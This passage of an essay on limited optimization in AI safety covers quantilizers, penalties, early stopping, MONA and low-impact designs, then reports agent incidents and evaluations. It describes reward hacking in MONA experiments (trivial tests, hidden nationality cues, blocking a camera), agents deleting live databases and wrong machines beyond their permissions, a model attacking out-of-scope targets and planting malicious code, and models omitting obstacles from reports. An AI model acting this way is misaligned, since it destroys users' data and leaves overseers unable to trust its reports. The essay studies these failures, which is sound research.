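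| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the penalized agents achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would give. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty also prevented a disaster, but it limited the agents to about 11 percent of that improvement.

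These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths of penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. But penalties on situations also worked across a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so the choice of strength would matter less for them.

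### When the base model only imitates people

Quantilizers and penalties both depend on a safe base, which in practice is usually a model trained to predict what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that using such a model as the base makes the usual penalty unreliable for advanced agents.

In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. It also gives more probability to simpler behavior, and "get as much reward as possible from now on" is very simple. An agent could therefore behave normally until something new happened, then switch to maximizing its reward and incur little penalty.

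Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized predictor. If both the agent's goal and the new event have short descriptions, the agent can get nearly the maximum reward for a small penalty, however safely the people in the training data behaved. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. They compare this with self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

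The same problem weakens the guarantee for quantilizers. Suppose people would cause a disaster one time in a million, but a model of them, in an unfamiliar situation, gives the disaster a probability of one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this model could then cause the disaster one time in ten.

Current systems are too weak to test the full argument. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty based on the open model Mixtral, and found that the trained model exploited Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They suggest instead an imitator that asks people for help when it is unsure what they would do. This avoids the problem in theory, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical version to test.

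### Stopping early

Developers could also stop training a system before its true performance starts to fall. Goldilocks' Law (Marklund and colleagues) implies that some limited amount of optimization can help, but it gives no rule for when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a rule from the geometry of training.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" treats all the possible ways of behaving as points in a space with flat boundaries, and each goal as a direction in that space. Training starts by moving in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true goal is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. When training reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow it, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal.

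Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most θ. The rule is to stop training when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times its initial value. Until then, every goal within θ of the proxy must be rising too. Training stops when the rate has fallen to half its initial value if θ is 30 degrees, or to 17 percent if θ is 10 degrees.

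The researchers tested this rule in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks of states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With it, the true reward never fell. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to stop training as soon as more training might lower the reward for any goal within the angle, even though it might still have raised the true reward.

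Early stopping depends on a good estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true goal. If the designers think the proxy is closer to the true goal than it is, stopping early may be no better than not stopping at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of the true reward. This seems feasible for a game or a small simulation, but it is much harder for goals about the whole world, because experts would have to judge situations that nobody has seen.

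### Short horizons with approval

Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward fell less when they trained agents to be short-sighted. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method around short-sightedness.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come much later, so an agent can learn a strategy whose early steps only make sense because of a trick at the end. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. The agent can still carry out a long project, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. It gets no credit for preparing a later trick unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

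Google DeepMind's researchers tested MONA on three tasks:

- **Programming.** A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. The MONA model got a lower reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Loans.** A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to make a decision. The data rewarded discrimination by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.
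- **Moving blocks.** An agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in two. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In the first two tasks, both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. This is good evidence that short-sighted training removes the incentive for multi-step tricks, at least in tasks the researchers designed to contain one.

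The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen model made the decision and approval depended on the result. The model being trained went back to hiding the applicant's nationality. Overseers therefore have to judge a step without knowing whether it worked, which is some of the most useful information about it.

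A learned overseer may be safe but unhelpful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the task with the blocks. In the original published data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never led to cheating and produced the intended behavior 99.9 percent of the time. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, the agent still didn't cheat, but it mostly failed to do the task, and its best rate of intended behavior was 11.9 percent. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the short training may be the main reason for the poor performance.

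MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write a program that just contains the expected answers. An agent also has a reason to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Because it is optimizing over a rich set of options, edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies can both occur within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage. For a very capable system, the steps may have to be very small.

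They also acknowledge that MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's move 37, because experts would not have approved of it in advance. In Go, this would be purely a loss. In a task with a rough goal, a plan that baffles experts might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the goal, and the experts may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid the ones that exploit mistakes. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough to detect and repair.

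### Low impact

Designers could leave the search unchanged and add a penalty for side effects. In a crude version from Yudkowsky's cauldron story, the AI may not move more than 50 kilograms of material. The rule covers only what the AI moves itself, so the AI uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which flood the workshop.

A better measure would also count what the other machines move. But as Arbital points out, an AI with a low-impact goal may try to push the measured impact as close to zero as it can. A hard search for low measured impact is likely to find plans whose effects the measure fails to count, so Goodhart's curse applies to the penalty as well as the goal.

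Arbital therefore recommends combining low impact with mild optimization. An AI asked to paint one car pink should get its impact fairly low and then stop reducing it, without looking for strange ways to lower the twentieth decimal place of the impact measure. Mild optimization also needs the impact penalty, because a very capable AI might find an easy plan that happened to turn whole galaxies into pink cars.

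### A maximizing stage inside the system

The hardest problem for all these designs is that a complex system makes many choices on the way to its final one. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that is likely enough to fill the cauldron, but the component that suggests plans minimizes disk space. "Keep pouring" may take less space to store than "pour four buckets, check the level and shut down". The component then suggests the shorter plan, the satisficer accepts it, and the workshop floods, even though no part of the system was instructed to use as much water as possible.

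A quantilizer can fail in the same way. Its guarantee is relative to its base distribution, so if a maximizing component supplies that distribution, the quantilizer chooses at random among plans that are already extreme.

The maximizing may also happen outside the system. An AI that searches mildly could write a program that searches for the highest-scoring schedule, run it and follow the result. A ban on building maximizers would have to define them, and Arbital notes that the boundary is unclear. For example, even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a particular temperature.

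However, not every maximizing stage is dangerous. Navigation software can safely find the shortest route on a map because its options are all routes, and none involves building roads or deceiving the driver. A stage can restore the extremes only if its options include harmful ones and its criterion favors them. Limited optimization may therefore still be possible despite the objection, but designers have to understand every stage that searches a rich set of options, including any that the system creates for itself. This is especially hard with a trained neural network, since nobody wrote its stages.

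Because of these difficulties, Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* advises designers to avoid running a dangerous search, rather than run it and rely on it to return a safe answer. One idea he connects with this advice is to limit how well an AI can model other minds. An AI with no detailed model of its supervisors would find it hard to plan how to manipulate them, so its designers would not need to list and forbid every form of manipulation.

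Yudkowsky sees two main obstacles. The first is that more resources and better thinking are useful for almost any goal, so an AI would have reasons to go beyond its limits at many points in its work, and designers would have to prevent this everywhere. The second is that general intelligence doesn't come in separate modules. If an AI uses the same abilities to think about cars and planes, designers can't make it good at one and bad at the other.

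His advice is easiest to follow when the job is narrow. An AI that designs bridges can probably do without a detailed model of its supervisors' minds, but one that teaches children or negotiates contracts needs to understand people well, and much of that understanding would also help it manipulate them.

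## How much do values matter for a system that does not search extreme options?

Suppose designers overcome these obstacles and build a system that doesn't search extreme options at any stage. An engineer tells it to "free up disk space on this server" and mentions nothing else that people value. If having complete values hardly matters without extreme search, the system should be able to carry out the order safely while knowing very little about what people want.

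### An order to free up disk space

A maximizer whose score was the amount of free space would delete every file it could, and would then have a reason to stop people from saving new ones. A limited system told to free 100 gigabytes stops once it has done so. It gains nothing by deleting more, and it doesn't look for strange methods when ordinary ones will do. It therefore has no systematic tendency to exploit whatever the order left out.

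The system can still destroy something important by accident. Suppose the server holds 1,000 folders of equal size, 20 of them contain data that nobody can replace, and the system has to delete ten folders to reach its target. A maximizer would delete all 20. If the limited system picks ten folders at random, it will delete 0.2 of the 20 on average, but it still has about an 18 percent chance of deleting at least one, which is too high for a cleanup tool.

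The quickest way to free up space on a server is to delete the largest folders, which often include databases and backups. Even a mild preference for finishing in a few steps can therefore lead a system to delete the data that people most want to keep.

The order is also ambiguous. "Free up" could mean deleting files, compressing them or moving them to another disk, and the engineer may have been thinking only of old logs. A limited search can also still have ordinary side effects. Deleting stored copies of downloaded software loses nothing permanently but might slow everyone down the next morning. And the order itself may be harmful, for example if the engineer wants to destroy records of a data breach before an investigator arrives. A limited search does not prevent this, because deleting the records is the obvious way to do what the engineer asked.

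To do the job safely, the system needs to know:

- which files somebody would miss, and which ones people can easily replace
- whose files they are, and whether this engineer may delete them
- whether anybody is using the server at the moment
- whether anyone can undo a deletion, and whether the backups are stored somewhere else
- when to stop and ask.

It doesn't need to know how much freedom is worth compared with knowledge, or what humanity would want after long reflection. The items on the list depend on what people value, since a file matters only if somebody would miss it. But local facts and conventions can substitute for knowing most of those values, which is why a competent system administrator can clean up a server for people without knowing their views on anything else.

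### Why a limited task should need less

According to Arbital, a task-limited system keeps its advantage only if further effort doesn't keep raising its score. A cleanup system that counted 200 gigabytes as better than 100 would lose that advantage. A system with a small job also needs only enough ability to do that job, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

Asking the user questions helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous. The page also assumes that users can find limited tasks worth doing. The people giving the orders therefore need some of the knowledge of values that the AI would otherwise need, because they have to decide what is worth asking for.

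Yudkowsky thinks researchers should consider sovereigns first, even though sovereigns may be impossibly hard to build. Researchers who start with limited tasks may drop problems from their list too early, but a list drawn up for sovereigns can be checked against each simpler design.

In the comments on the page, he compares two systems. One takes short-term orders, avoids unnecessary effects and describes its plans so that people can check them. The other runs something like coherent extrapolated volition and decides for itself what is good in the long term. He gives more than a 50 percent chance that the second would be much harder to build. But he allows that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, and to keep doing it as the AI changes. In that case, the second might be only 1 percent harder to build.

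### A cautious burrito-maker

Christiano doubted that a limited system could manage with so little knowledge of its users, and he and Yudkowsky debated this under the same page. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes a burrito but can't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making a burrito is truly the right thing to do. He thought it could still be safe if it avoided needless effects and told people about any large effects it expected.

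The AI is cautious partly in how it draws its categories. Given some example burritos, it would look for a fairly simple definition that covers them and as little else as possible. A passage that Christiano (2016) responds to in a separate comment explains why. Designers could show the AI a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it a bad example, but they would then have to think of every other way a burrito could kill someone. If none of the good examples contains the toxin, a cautious AI should leave it out even though nobody mentioned it. Similarly, a cautious cleanup system that had seen engineers delete only temporary files and old logs would delete only those.

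Christiano preferred "act-based" agents, which predict what their users would want or approve of in the short term. A comment on Arbital applies the idea to an AI told to paint all the cars pink. The AI treats the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. It learns to avoid big side effects because people reject plans that have them.

He saw little hope for a rule like "do no harm" that didn't require predicting what the user would call harm. The disk example supports his view. Deleting 40,000 temporary files changes far more files than deleting one database, but the engineer would object only to losing the database. A system that counts changes without predicting objections would request approval for the wrong deletion.

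To show how prediction could replace supervision, Christiano imagined starting with a genie that is safe when people supervise it. Whenever this genie would consult a person, a modified version usually predicts the person's answer and acts on that, and only occasionally asks. He made two claims about this "pseudo-genie":

- **Weak claim.** It will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too.
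- **Strong claim.** If the person behaves sensibly, it will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie would have failed too.

He set aside one exception, in which the AI believes it is in a simulation and makes absurd predictions for that reason.

Christiano expected prediction errors but thought that most would be harmless. An AI that misjudges its user may briefly do something the user doesn't want, which is regrettable but very different from intelligently pursuing an alien goal. He didn't expect a pseudo-genie to predict that its user would give orders leading to the user's own death, and he thought it could avoid this mistake without fully understanding human values. He also thought that real supervision would soon become impractical, because people might need advice from other AI systems to make a decision, and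 those systems would need human decisions too.

Yudkowsky answered that a correct prediction can also be dangerous, because a search through many plans could find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would then kill the user. Christiano had already accepted a version of this. He thought a trained classifier could recognize most of the orders people would strongly object to, but that it might fail if something optimized plans to get past it. The objection is much weaker if the search is limited, as this section assumes, so that assumption favors Christiano.

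Two of Yudkowsky's other objections don't depend on a strong search. In one, a person looks into ten barrels that the AI can't see into. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI still predicts "red". The guess is reasonable given the evidence, but the person can easily see that it's wrong. Yudkowsky considered such cases the main reason to keep people involved.

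Yudkowsky's remaining worry was that small errors could add up. Suppose an engineer would object to something important in one round of work out of every 100. A system that always acts on the likeliest answer would predict "no objection" every time and be right in 99 percent of rounds. But if the rounds are independent, a real engineer has a 63 percent chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds. The system could instead draw its predictions at random in proportion to their probabilities, although the objection might then come at the wrong moment. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that an objection would become more likely the longer the problem continued. Yudkowsky thought a system with a partial understanding of people could still miss this, particularly if things got worse gradually.

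By the end, they mostly agreed about the weak claim. Yudkowsky still doubted that the AIs people ought to build would predict their users reliably at the most critical moments. Christiano thought that once people had a safe genie, they would have a fairly clear research path toward removing the human involvement. He attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research rather than different levels of optimism.

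A direct test would be to give the same thousand orders to two agents. The first would know little about its users but would stay close to past practice, change as little as possible and ask before any large step. The second would act on its predictions of what users would object to and would rarely ask. The results would favor Yudkowsky if the first agent did useful work safely without constantly asking questions, and the second made rare but serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. They would favor Christiano if the first agent couldn't tell which steps were large without a good model of its users, and the second agent's mistakes were mostly small and easy to reverse.

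### Accidents with ordinary orders

Coding agents now carry out orders like the one to free up disk space, and some have destroyed data in the process. None of the agents in the following cases needed an extreme search to do the damage.

Some agents understood the order but got a technical detail wrong. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a Reddit user who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex to clean up temporary Python folders. A misplaced backslash in its script erased the contents of a whole drive. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis of a similar accident with Anthropic's Claude Code, whose deletion command listed three folders and then the symbol for the user's entire home directory. In July 2026, after a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the most common cause was that the model tried to set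 up a temporary directory by changing the setting for the home directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This mostly happened when users gave it full access without a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

Complete values would not have prevented any of these accidents. The agents lacked a correct understanding of what their commands would do.

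In other cases, the agents lacked information about their surroundings. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in a test environment for PocketOS, a small software company. According to Techzine, the company's founder said the agent tried to fix the problem on its own with an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider then deleted the company's live database and its backups. Another founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost two and a half years of data when Claude Code ran destructive commands while moving a website to a new server. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance on the agent and too few safeguards. To avoid these losses,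 the agents needed information about what their commands could affect and where the backups were.

But the PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit had likewise wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though the user had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). Both agents had been told what they needed to know and failed to act on it, so more information about human values might not have helped either of them.

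OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, contains the clearest example of missing knowledge about people. A user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. A person would understand that permission to delete one machine doesn't extend to another with a similar name.

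OpenAI traces such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and to a habit of assuming that anything users haven't clearly prohibited is allowed. An agent with this habit needs a separate ban for every bad action, so it has part of the nearest unblocked strategy problem even if it doesn't search extreme options.

### Tests in simulated workplaces

These reports don't show how common accidents are, because people don't usually report cleanups that go well. OpenAI measured improper actions more systematically when it tested GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6. It placed models in simulated workplace software for email, sales, project management and similar work. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Some runs included a confirmation policy, which told the model when to ask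 for the user's approval. The table shows the percentage of improper outcomes.

| Improper outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types combined | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaking data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
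| Weakening security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive actions | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Written rules about when to ask cut GPT-5.6 Sol's improper outcomes by more than half, without changing what the model had learned about people. This supports Yudkowsky's view that simple caution can help a lot. But Astra did better without the rules than Sol did with them, as Christiano would expect if good judgment about users matters most. The comparison can't settle the argument, because OpenAI also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so its improvement may come from greater caution, better predictions about users, or both.

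Astra made no destructive mistakes in these tests, but it still leaked data and made unauthorized purchases. A model can learn to treat almost any deletion as risky. To avoid leaks, it has to know who may see what information, which depends much more on relationships and expectations that nobody wrote down.

Serious mistakes are rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and looked for serious mistakes, which it defined as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, somebody asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. Astra couldn't get access through the normal method, so it wrote the users directly into the database. OpenAI's definition depends on predicting what users would object to, which suggests that it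 is hard to describe safe work without such predictions.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released two further models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's findings. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents' work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. Such omissions would weaken supervision of even a simple cleanup. If an agent can't open a folder and doesn't mention it, the engineer may believe it checked everything.

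### A need that grows with the task

A system that does not search extreme options may need only rough, partial knowledge of values, but it does need some. None of these accidents happened because an agent had the wrong view of population ethics or overlooked people's wish to avoid boredom, so the claim that completeness is largely irrelevant without extreme search is right about the hardest questions about values. But a cleanup agent that knew nothing about what people would mind losing could not do its job safely, even without extreme search.

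How much it needs depends on the scope of the order:

| Order | What the system needs to know about people |
|---|---|
| Delete these five named files | Almost nothing, if the user may delete them |
| Free up 100 gigabytes on this server | Which data people would miss and who may delete it |
| Run a hospital's computers for a year on a fixed budget | Which services patients depend on, who may see which records, and which risks are worth paying to avoid |
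| Create as much storage as possible worldwide | Everything that would be disastrous to lose |

Values matter more as a job gets wider, as the example with 1,000 folders shows. An agent that deletes one folder at random has a 2 percent chance of destroying irreplaceable data. The chance is 18 percent with ten folders, 88 percent with 100, and 100 percent with all 1,000. A wider job affects more of the things that the order didn't mention, even if the agent doesn't seek them out.

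Optimization pressure also affects behavior well before a system becomes a maximizer. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it was more persistent when it reasoned for longest. The effect was sometimes stronger when its instructions emphasized persistence.

In a test included in OpenAI's report on Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity problems in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes invented identities to gain software developers' trust and get malicious code into their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. It often suspected that the environment was simulated,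 so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, one clearer instruction prevented most of these attacks, whereas a world-optimizer would need a great many such instructions.

The need for values can also rise suddenly, as it did when the agents in the traffic simulation became large enough to find a harmful strategy. For a given job, though, a limited system has a large advantage over a maximizer because most of its options resemble cases that people have already judged, where learned values are most reliable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that an incomplete goal can leave people better off as long as the system makes small changes from a familiar starting point.

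Designers can limit the harm from some mistakes without teaching the system anything. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup beyond the agent's reach, its engineers could have restored most of the data, whatever the agent knew about the company's customers. But a backup can't help when an agent sends a confidential document to the wrong person, and leaks were the most common remaining improper outcome when Astra had the confirmation policy.
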